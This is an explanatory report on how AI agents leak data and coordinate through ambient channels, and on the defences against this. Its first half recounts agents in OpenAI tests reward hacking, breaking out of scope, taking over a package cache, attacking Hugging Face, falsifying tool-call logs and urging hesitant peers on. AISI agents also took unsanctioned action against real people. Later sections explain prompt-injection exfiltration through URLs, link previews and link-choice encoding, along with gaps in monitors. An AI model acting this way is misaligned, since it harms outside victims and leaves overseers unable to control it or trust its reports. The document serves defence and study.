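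By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) mentions thousands of agents, which is too high for the board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in the same tests.

Each name could carry only a little text, but the agents got around this by cutting files into pieces, putting each piece in a separate name and reassembling them at the other end. Limiting the size of messages therefore does little unless their number is limited too. More than a million of the board's 1.2 million entries were such pieces, which together made up at least 5,855 files.

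The agents also developed rules for working together. Some set up directories as personal mailboxes. Others claimed control of shared files and could veto a plan or ask the rest to hold off. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, agents started cryptographically signing important messages so that readers could check who had sent them. The rules often worked poorly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

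About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, using login details that other people had left exposed online and vulnerabilities the agents found in Hugging Face's software.

### Ambient features and break-ins

The incident combined uses of the cache that its settings allowed with real break-ins.

| What the agents did | What made it possible | Break-in? |
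|---|---|---|
| Saw other agents' package requests | The cache kept the requests and showed them to every user | No |
| Left notes in stored files | Login details that OpenAI had issued | No |
| Left notes in directory names | The basic access needed to install packages | No |
| Requested web pages with made-up names, which the cache then stored | The cache's automatic record of requests | No |
| Reached the internet through the cache | The cache's own connection and vulnerabilities in the cache | Yes |
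| Took control of the cache | Vulnerabilities in the cache | Yes |
| Entered Hugging Face's systems | Exposed login details and vulnerabilities | Yes |

The made-up page names are the clearest example of an ambient feature. Wijk and colleagues report that agents used them for the earliest known board after the rebuild, about five hours before the directory board carried its first message. An agent made an ordinary request for a page, and the cache automatically stored the page's name. Another agent could then read the name as a message. Something similar happened on the shopping sites, but here the agents did it on purpose.

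Notes in files and directories are a less pure case, because the agent created the file or directory. The cache provided the ambient part by keeping the note and showing it to everyone. Writing these notes was also permitted only in a technical sense. OpenAI's software allowed agents to write to the cache, but the company wanted them to use it only for installing packages.

In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi argues that the agents should never have had write access, which became a message board because all the models shared one copy of Artifactory. The criticism is fair for the notes in files and directories. But removing write access might not have stopped agents from using made-up page names, because a cache has to store something about what it has fetched.

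### Why the messages came back

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the damaged cache offline, built a new one, blocked the known route to administrator rights, removed the shared login details from new sandboxes and restricted the requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased every message on the board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new cache failed. By 8 July agents had regained internet access, and that evening they were leaving messages for one another.

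Many sandboxes used the new cache and could see what others had put there, so a message board was still possible. Removing the shared login details didn't help because, according to OpenAI, an agent could create directories without logging in. The repairs targeted the takeover of the cache because the security team had been investigating that. The managers responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they had no reason to look for other places where agents could write.

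The agents had also changed. OpenAI points out that the model behind the new board had trained during the weeks when agents could use the old board and reach the internet. Deleting the old messages in a rebuild would not remove anything the model learned during that training.

The events of 8 July suggest that this mattered. The agent that started the directory board did not know that others had already started one using page names, so agents arrived at the same idea separately, by different methods, within hours. They didn't need to read an old message, as long as they had a shared place to write and a task they couldn't solve.

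According to Scientific American, agents re-created the board "by another method". Researchers quoted by Axios argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The rebuild is only weak evidence for that claim, because OpenAI had not yet tried to close the routes for messages. It does show that repairing one route does not close the others.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and tools that earlier agents had left in openly readable parts of the new cache, and used them to regain administrator rights. The earlier agents did not have to be running at the time. The next day OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and it later removed Artifactory from the sandboxes.

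### OpenAI's four explanations

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals.

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Many agents looked for a way to cheat.

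OpenAI's review of earlier training found that cheating had increased and that training had sometimes rewarded it. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Before OpenAI published this review, Willison (2026) had suspected that the start of the behaviour during training was a key to the incident.

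One piece of evidence on persistence is that most of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed. If the 93 per cent figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) interprets the figure as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. Time may explain part of it, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. An agent that solves its task quickly stops before it has much chance to find other agents, so hard tasks and long time limits probably reinforced each other.

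The tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved are also not the same set as the impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended vulnerability. That is more than the 22 per cent of tasks the models had never solved. One explanation is that OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it, so some "solved" tasks may have had no proper solution.

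OpenAI trains agents in teams and gives some of them an official tool for assigning work and exchanging results. It thinks the unauthorised communication arose because the habit of communicating spread to agents without the tool. Often an agent first left a note to aid its own memory or to test a system. Another agent then found the note, inferred that it was not alone and replied.

OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they trained in teams, but OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison.

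The tendency to adopt other agents' goals is visible in the messages. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Although no outsider had hijacked these agents, such a message can influence an agent that reads it much as a planted instruction would. Any agent that can read a shared board is exposed to this influence, whatever its developers have told it to do.

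Agents could also restrain one another. When one agent considered e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, it asked on the board first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

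### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the contents of the main board. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The two accounts agree on the main points. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through the cache, and joined the attack, although many recognised that it was out of bounds. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. The accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI gave the researchers the records and used their findings in its own analysis.

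OpenAI's technical report and Wijk and colleagues differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The report stresses that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents had already discovered how to calculate the correct flags, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

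The belief was wrong because OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. OpenAI's public summary also describes this mistake, which puts it closer than the technical report to METR's account on this point. If METR's account is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack, because they already had the answers.

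The two accounts also differ about the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the result of a tool call in at least 96 records, about 7 per cent. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI may have been describing attempts during training rather than the July tests. If not, the two statements are hard to reconcile.

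The falsified results were small experiments, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible. Still, they show that a tool log may incorrectly record even an agent's explicit actions if the agent can interfere with the system that runs its tools.

The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records date from 7 July onward, so it could not test OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

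The researchers also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the researchers could check them against the board. The percentages for motives are much less certain because they depend on the model's interpretation of the agents' reasoning, which the researchers did not have time to check closely.

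### Notes on GitHub

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that this behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's explanation centres on its own training. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July, in which AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

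One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

This was less of an ambient channel than the package cache, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the agents did not escape from their sandboxes, and posting a message on GitHub is an explicit action. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, made the related point in Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents that involved different failures.

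The agents found one another in similar ways. In both cases they were supposed to work alone, had difficult tasks and could write somewhere that later agents would look. As with the shopping sites in BrowseComp, someone else owned the service, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. But AISI warns against drawing general conclusions from a small number of events under unusually permissive conditions.

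### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to discover the message board before the attack. The earliest known sign was a file that an agent wrote to the cache on 20 April, three weeks before the first note, though its significance would have been hard to recognise at the time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

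On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the internal network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using the cache as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

The 4 July outage led to another investigation, which uncovered the cache takeover. But the people leading the response did not learn what their colleagues had seen in May and June. Tests resumed on 7 July. When Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

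The alerts responded to network scanning, an outage and, on 19 July, unusual use of credentials, which are signs of a break-in or a fault. None was designed to detect messages between agents, so a quieter group that only exchanged notes might have triggered none of them. The board did leave plenty of evidence in the cache, where the main storage area held about 20 million entries by 20 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that fewer than 5 per cent of the entries that were not messages came from ordinary use.

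OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But people at OpenAI had already identified the message board by 27 June, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests.

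## Which controls close these channels, and what do they miss?

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and at OpenAI nobody stopped the tests in time. Other controls work automatically at different points between the text an agent reads and the server that receives a request, and each has its own gap.

| Control | What it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training and filtering | The model and the text it reads | Attacks that the model or filter fails to resist |
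| Removing active content | The agent's answer | Missed formats, and other software that handles the answer |
| Fetching through a proxy | The request | Data written into the address |
| Address-origin rules | The exact address | The choice among permitted addresses |
| Network allowlists | The destination | What a permitted service does with the data |
| Information-flow control | The data and its permitted readers | Software that the tracking doesn't reach |

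### Training the model and filtering its input

Developers can train a model to treat what it reads as information rather than instructions, and add a classifier to catch planted text. When these defenses work, they protect every outward channel, because the attacker can't get the agent to write a secret into an image address or a server's name.

A model's own suspicion doesn't reliably stop it from saving false information to memory. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger tried ten times to make Claude Opus 4.7 save false information in its long-term memory. The model suspected an injection or questioned the request every time, but still saved the information in five trials.

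Filters can also block legitimate work. When Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents in *SPIDES*, safety classifiers for two Claude models stopped some legitimate tasks because they involved login details or phishing messages.

trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends putting the main barrier at the outgoing request. An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, whereas there are far fewer ways for a request to leave.

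### Cleaning the answer and proxying the request

A sanitizer like the one Google uses for Gemini stops users from seeing some pictures and fails on any format it doesn't cover. It also has to run in every version of a product. OpenAI's 2023 check on image addresses was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

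A proxy like the one Signal uses for link previews usually adds only a short delay, but it still passes on any secret in the address. It becomes an effective barrier only when its operator limits which addresses it will fetch.

### OpenAI's rule: the address must already be public

When OpenAI published its approach in January 2026, it considered limiting agents to a list of trusted sites insufficient because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

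OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public, using the records of its crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain something from a particular user's mailbox.

1. The agent is about to fetch an address automatically.
2. OpenAI's software compares the whole address with the crawler's record.
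3. If the address is there, the agent can load it.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

In the earlier invented example, the crawler might well have recorded `https://pictures.example/kettle.png`, but nothing would have led it to record the same address with `?note=blue-teapot` at the end. The request carrying the secret would therefore not go out automatically.

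OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that the warning can show users what information would be sent out. The same mechanism covers pages opened in the Atlas browser and searches by Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations.

This protection interrupts users, even for links they may want to open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search whose link reveals that the user lives in London. Sites can also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and then every link to them needs confirmation.

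OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the URL itself. A page with a public URL can still contain hostile instructions, and an agent can still convey information through its choice of public URLs. Rehberger described this second weakness in 2023, and Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges it in the technical paper on the new rule.

The rule also protects only the features that use it, and Rehberger doubts that every developer at OpenAI will know about it. An agent's message in Slack goes to servers that OpenAI doesn't control, so to prevent a leak there, OpenAI would have to check the links before the agent posts them.

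### Claude's rule: the address must already be in the conversation

Anthropic's rule needs no record of the public web. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs
- the result of an earlier web search or web fetch

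Claude can't compose an address and then open it. This rule works even for a page published a minute ago, which a crawler may not have found, and the user doesn't have to confirm the fetch. Developers can also restrict the tool to chosen domains and limit the number of fetches, although Anthropic sets no limit by default.

When Anthropic introduced the tool, Willison (2025) hoped it would accept only addresses from the user, but it also accepted addresses from earlier results, which an outsider may have written.

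Claude's ordinary chat assistant keeps a summary of what it knows about a user and can search past conversations. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that Claude could leak some of this information to a hostile site by choosing one link after another to spell it out, even though every address was permitted.

Claude resisted cruder instructions but cooperated when given a plausible pretext. Paul's own server received his name, employer and home town while the conversation looked harmless. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic paid no reward for the report, saying it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

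That repair may not cover every product built on Claude. Anthropic's current developer documentation still lists earlier fetches among the sources permitted by default. Developers can now switch off each source separately, and those whose agents handle private data should consider excluding fetched pages.

The documentation also describes how an address Claude composed can become permitted. If a tool prints text that Claude gave it, or quotes that text in an error message, an address in that text can enter the conversation as a tool result. The rule checks where an address appeared, not who wrote it. Developers can exclude tools that repeat their input this way. The fetch tool separately refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or key the user did not supply, but this check doesn't stop Claude from conveying information through its choice of links.

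### How much can a choice carry?

If the receiver can distinguish N possible requests, each request carries at most log2 N bits. With 1,024 permitted addresses, that limit is 10 bits per request, because 2^10 = 1,024. At that rate, 13 requests are enough to send a 128-bit encryption key.

An agent that could write its own addresses would need far fewer requests to send the same data. If it could freely fill 200 characters of an address from a set of 64 symbols, each character would carry 6 bits, so a single request could carry 1,200 bits, enough for nine 128-bit keys. An origin rule that leaves 1,024 choices limits each request to 10 bits, which is 120 times less.

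That is a large improvement for long documents but a small one for short secrets. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, slightly under 20 bits, so two requests are enough to send it. The calculation gives an upper limit, and a real attack may carry less because the model refuses or makes mistakes.

Other restrictions change the total as follows, if the site learns nothing from the timing of requests.

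| Arrangement | Most that the site can learn |
|---|---|
| 13 requests among 1,024 addresses, in a visible order | 130 bits |
| The same, but no address may repeat | 129.9 bits |
| 13 different addresses, with the order hidden | About 97 bits |
| 5 requests among 1,024 addresses, in a visible order | 50 bits |
| 0 to 13 requests to one fixed address | 3.8 bits |
| All 1,024 addresses fetched on a fixed schedule | 0 bits |

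A fixed destination prevents the agent from choosing the address, but the site can still count the requests. A count from 0 to 13 has 14 possible values, so it can carry up to about 3.8 bits (log2 14). If the site can also see when each request arrives, it may learn more.

Rehberger suggests keeping copies of fetched pages, or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. The table shows that these measures barely limit the channel when the agent has a thousand addresses to choose from. They matter more on a small site, but an agent that visits 36 pages once each can still encode about 138 bits in the order of its visits, enough for the key. If the site can see only which of the 36 pages the agent visited, the limit is 36 bits.

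Prefetching, or loading pages before anyone asks for them, removes the channel only if the agent can't influence which pages are loaded or when. A server could download an entire software manual every night and let the agent read the stored copy. The manual's publisher would see the same requests whatever the agent read. But a browser that prefetches links from an agent's answer creates a leak, because the agent chooses the requests.

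Full prefetching is practical for a manual or a fixed set of software packages, but not for the open web. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies for a similar reason, which leaves out recent pages.

### Network allowlists

With a network allowlist, a firewall around the agent's sandbox blocks requests to any destination not on the list, regardless of the model's output or which program in the sandbox makes the request. Tasks fail when they need an unlisted site, and somebody has to maintain the list.

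The list of permitted services doesn't control who receives the data sent to them. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger demonstrated a leak through Anthropic's API from the environment where Claude runs code, which had recently gained network access. An attacker can have an account on the same service as the victim, and a rule that checks only the service's name would allow data to go to either account.

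Redirects cause a related problem. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a type of claude.com address that forwarded visitors to any site without checking it. Google's advertising system checked links by their host name, so an attacker could place an advertisement that showed claude.com but led somewhere else. That redirect brought victims to the attack, but a redirect could also carry data out if a fetch tool checks only the first address. The tool needs to check each new destination before following a redirect.

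A domain on the list for Anthropic's fetch tool includes its subdomains, and letters from another alphabet can make a hostile domain name look like a familiar one. Anthropic advises developers to use only basic Latin characters in the list and to review it regularly.

### Tracking the data with CaMeL and FIDES

The controls on addresses and destinations mostly don't check what the data is or who may see it. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, keeps them attached when software copies or combines the data, and checks them before an action. Two systems from 2025 apply this old security method to agents: CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by a team at Microsoft.

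Both build on a design by Willison that divides the work between two models. One plans and acts but doesn't directly read untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent project e-mails to go to a manager, and one e-mail contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the original system would handle such a request:

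1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the e-mails, summarise them and send the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The reading model produces the summary, and the interpreter stores it with tags that limit how the program may use it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags.

The hostile e-mail can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

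FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan as it goes. It labels each piece of data with whether the system can trust it and who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive text that draws on both.

The planning model's context also has a label, which becomes stricter as the model reads untrusted or confidential material. To avoid this, FIDES can store a result as a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. If the next step depends on those contents, such as whether an e-mail proposes a meeting, the reading model can return a plain yes or no, because a single bit is unlikely to contain an effective instruction.

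FIDES then applies two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data, and information may go only to people entitled to read it.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. When FIDES enforced its policies, none succeeded, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. Without policy enforcement, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so the division between two models did not stop every attack by itself.

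Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks across the four settings. FIDES with its policies completed 50 per cent. With the same policies, the ordinary agent completed only 42 per cent, because every untrusted document it read restricted what it could do next.

Some of that loss was intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables, and the stronger model o1 did better. Both models are old by December 2026, so the 50 per cent figure probably overstates what a current agent would lose.

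CaMeL's policy checks also make it less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that they halve the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. The paper's own agent, with enforcement always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without the checks, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

The same team found ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking. In one, a secret determines whether the program changes a variable. If the program skips the change, CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. In another, software outside the tracked program keeps retrying after a policy blocks an attempt. Each attempt's success or failure can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that their own system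 tracks information correctly within stated limits.

*SPIDES* later extended the method to browsers, a setting closer to real use, where one "click" command might follow a link or delete an account. Website owners label the parts of their pages, and the system hides untrusted or private parts until the agent needs them. On 28 test websites, the agents completed between 67.1 and 86.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded, even though the researchers assumed that an attacker could dictate the model's output whenever it read untrusted content.

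That result depends on correct labels, which few real websites provide. The agents also needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task. The experiment assumed an ideal user who always recognised an unsafe request, but real users get tired of approving things.

Systems with several agents need more preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL's planner needs a description of each tool's output format, because it writes its program before seeing any output. Developers can usually write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

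Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for this technique in GitHub Copilot's command-line program and in the company's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's connector can now label material from public repositories as untrusted and from private ones as confidential. The command-line program enforces policies only for selected tools, so its protection is still far from complete.

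### Do the labels reach ambient features?

CaMeL and FIDES normally check policies just before a tool call, but an image leak like EchoLeak happens after the agent has finished, when a browser displays the answer. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless in their main design, so the standard check would miss such a leak. They note that developers can also check answers, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels when software displays them. Policy checks can cover images, but only if someone has recognized that loading an image can leak data.

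Preventing leaks through link previews takes the same foresight. In Costa and colleagues' Slack tests, an agent that had read untrusted text could still send messages if they contained no web address and went only to permitted readers. The rule against addresses also prevents previews. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams checks whether a channel's members may read a message, but not the server behind a link, although Teams fetches links for previews. The policy is only an example, but a developer who copied it would leave data able to leak through previews.

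Logs and shared caches are harder to cover. The software that records a tool call, or copies the record to an outside company, doesn't itself make a tool call. The labels would help only if they stayed attached to the log line and every program that received it enforced them. In OpenAI's package cache, a policy could have treated each request as a message to every other agent that could see it, but somebody would first have had to realise that the cache displayed the requests. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing, and what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls.

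Some of these controls can also miss misaligned agents. Microsoft's sample policy lets private data leave if nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context, on the assumption that the user wanted this. *SPIDES* does the same for some actions, and its threat model assumes that the model is trustworthy. A misaligned agent may never have read anything untrusted, so it would pass the check. To guard against such agents, a developer has to enforce the limits on who can read the data in every case, and accept more blocked tasks and requests for approval.

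### Switch features off, or put them behind an intermediary?

Developers who switch a feature off don't have to predict everything it might do. A disabled feature sends no requests, so it doesn't need a list of safe services, and a tester can confirm this by checking that no requests arrive. After seeing how well models find ways around firewalls, Willison wrote in August 2026 that he wanted to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

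But an agent may need what the feature provides. A coding agent without software packages can't do much of its job, and programmers who lose an editor's useful help may turn the whole feature back on. An intermediary can keep most of the benefit by fetching material from approved sources and giving the agent a copy.

OpenAI's package cache was an intermediary of this kind, and it gave agents a way to leave messages and reach the internet. A safer version would hold only packages that people had chosen in advance, accept no text from agents and hide its records from them. It would also never connect to the internet in response to an agent's request. Developers would then have to wait for somebody to add a missing package, a real drawback but probably an acceptable one for agents running difficult, unsupervised tests.

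The choice of control should depend on whether the agent needs the fetched material for its task. Preview images, external fonts and code editor hints mainly serve a person, who can still ask for them, so they should be off by default when an agent writes the content. An agent may need packages and reference manuals, so it should get them through a restricted intermediary.

An agent that must search the open web and read private records fits neither arrangement well. One option is to let it finish searching before it opens the records, and then block further requests to outside sites. Its answer could still repeat a falsehood from a hostile page, but it could no longer send the records out through a web request.

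## Do current tests detect these channels?

A developer who turns off link previews or adds an allowlist needs to check that the change worked. Most published security tests for agents can't show this, because they cover only the agent's actions, not how other software reacted to them.

### Four places to look for a leak

A tester can look for a leak in four places:

1. the final answer, which is what the user reads
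2. the tool calls, including what the agent wrote into each one
3. the state of the environment afterwards, such as which files have changed and which messages the agent has sent
4. the network traffic, meaning the requests that computers actually made

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that appears in neither the final answer nor the tool calls. A user asks an agent to find invented references in a bibliography. The agent's skill for this task contains an instruction, added by an attacker, to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script sends the user's private login keys to an outside server and then checks the references as usual.

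The user gets the expected answer. The log of tool calls contains one command, which ran the script without an error. Inspecting the files afterwards wouldn't reveal the leak either, since the keys are still in place. The leak appears only if the tester records the network traffic or which files each program opened. AgentSpy, the researchers' monitoring system, records both from outside the agent, even for programs that the agent's commands start. In a harmless run, a single entry in the agent's own log covered 35 connections to a database of publications.

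When an agent leaks a secret through a link preview, the tool call contains the whole address, so a tester who knows about previews can find the secret there. But AgentSpy monitors only the agent's own machine, so it doesn't capture the preview request, which comes from the messaging service's servers. To observe that request, the tester has to control the server that the link points to.

Network traffic can also reveal behaviour that a test wasn't designed to detect. AISI's *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* explains how the institute discovered that its agents were acting against real people. On 28 July 2026, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The behaviour had started on 25 July, but AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the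 alert.

Checking only final answers can miss most of what goes wrong inside a team of agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave agents simulated office tasks along with private data that they mostly didn't need. When agents worked in teams, unnecessary private data appeared in the final answer in 27.2 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 68.9 per cent when the researchers also counted such data in messages between agents and in shared memory.

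The paper states that output checks miss "41.7% of violations", but that figure is the difference between those two percentages, so it is a share of all runs. Output checks miss about 61 per cent of the runs with a leak. The paper also defines a leak more broadly than exfiltration, since it counts a message to a teammate that contains more than the task requires.

### The Silent Egress experiment

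Lan and colleagues did measure network traffic in their February 2026 experiment with automatic previews. Each page contained an instruction to send private data from the model's context to a server the researchers ran, and they counted the requests it received.

They varied where the instruction appeared (title, description, main text or link text), whether the link led to the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

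A request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 per cent, which the paper's summary gives as roughly 0.89. The rate was 99 per cent when the agent had to send the secret whole and 77 per cent when it had to send pieces. The other headline figure, that 95 per cent of attacks left no sign in the final answer, counts only the 423 successful attacks, so it amounts to about 402 runs, or 84 per cent of the total.

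A "success" here means that any request arrived, whether or not it contained a secret. A separate measure counts the runs in which the first request carried all or part of the secret, which happened in 295 runs, or 61 per cent. More pieces may have arrived later, but the paper's figures can't show how many, because they give a lower rate for the first three requests together than for the first alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

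The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the server. The planted instructions therefore almost certainly caused the requests.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker. They used a small model with the secrets already in its context, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) explained only how to call tools. The data left through an explicit tool call, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a preview itself carries data out. It didn't test name lookups either.

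Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably. The evidence for this is mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the hijacking contest that CAISI summarised, found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with the 88 per cent figure, because people in the contest were inventing attacks as they went along, but they are a good reason not to apply that figure to leading models.

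### Warnings to the model and blocks on the network

Lan and colleagues then compared defences by running each one 30 times against the version of the attack that used an instruction in the page's main text, a direct link and a whole secret.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
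| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist of domains | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0 | 0 |

With the allowlist, the agent tried to send the data every time, and the network rule blocked it every time. Warnings reduced the number of attempts, but more than half of the attacks still worked. The tags alone made no difference.

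The last two rows are puzzling because a filter that inspects outgoing requests should not change how often the agent tries to make them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while that filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filter. They also suggest that the model sometimes disguised the secret when the word filter was on. A disguised secret should have got past that filter and reached the server, but nothing arrived.

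The test was unusually easy for the suspicious-address filter, which blocked any address with the word "collect" in its path, because the researchers' own server used that word. It was also easy for the allowlist, because the attacker's domain was not on it. In the Copilot leaks, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft service, so an allowlist of this kind would have let the request through. The experiment supports blocking requests on the network over relying on warnings to a model like this one, but it is weaker evidence for any particular filter.

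### What the benchmarks simulate

Researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that became the usual way to compare defences against prompt injection. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo's scoring programs inspect the environment after each run, for example to see whether the agent sent an e-mail. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrongly describe the benchmark as checking only final outputs.

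The environment is simulated, however. When an agent posts a link in AgentDojo's version of Slack, the message goes into a record and no preview bot fetches the page. An agent could therefore pass every test there and still leak data in real Slack.

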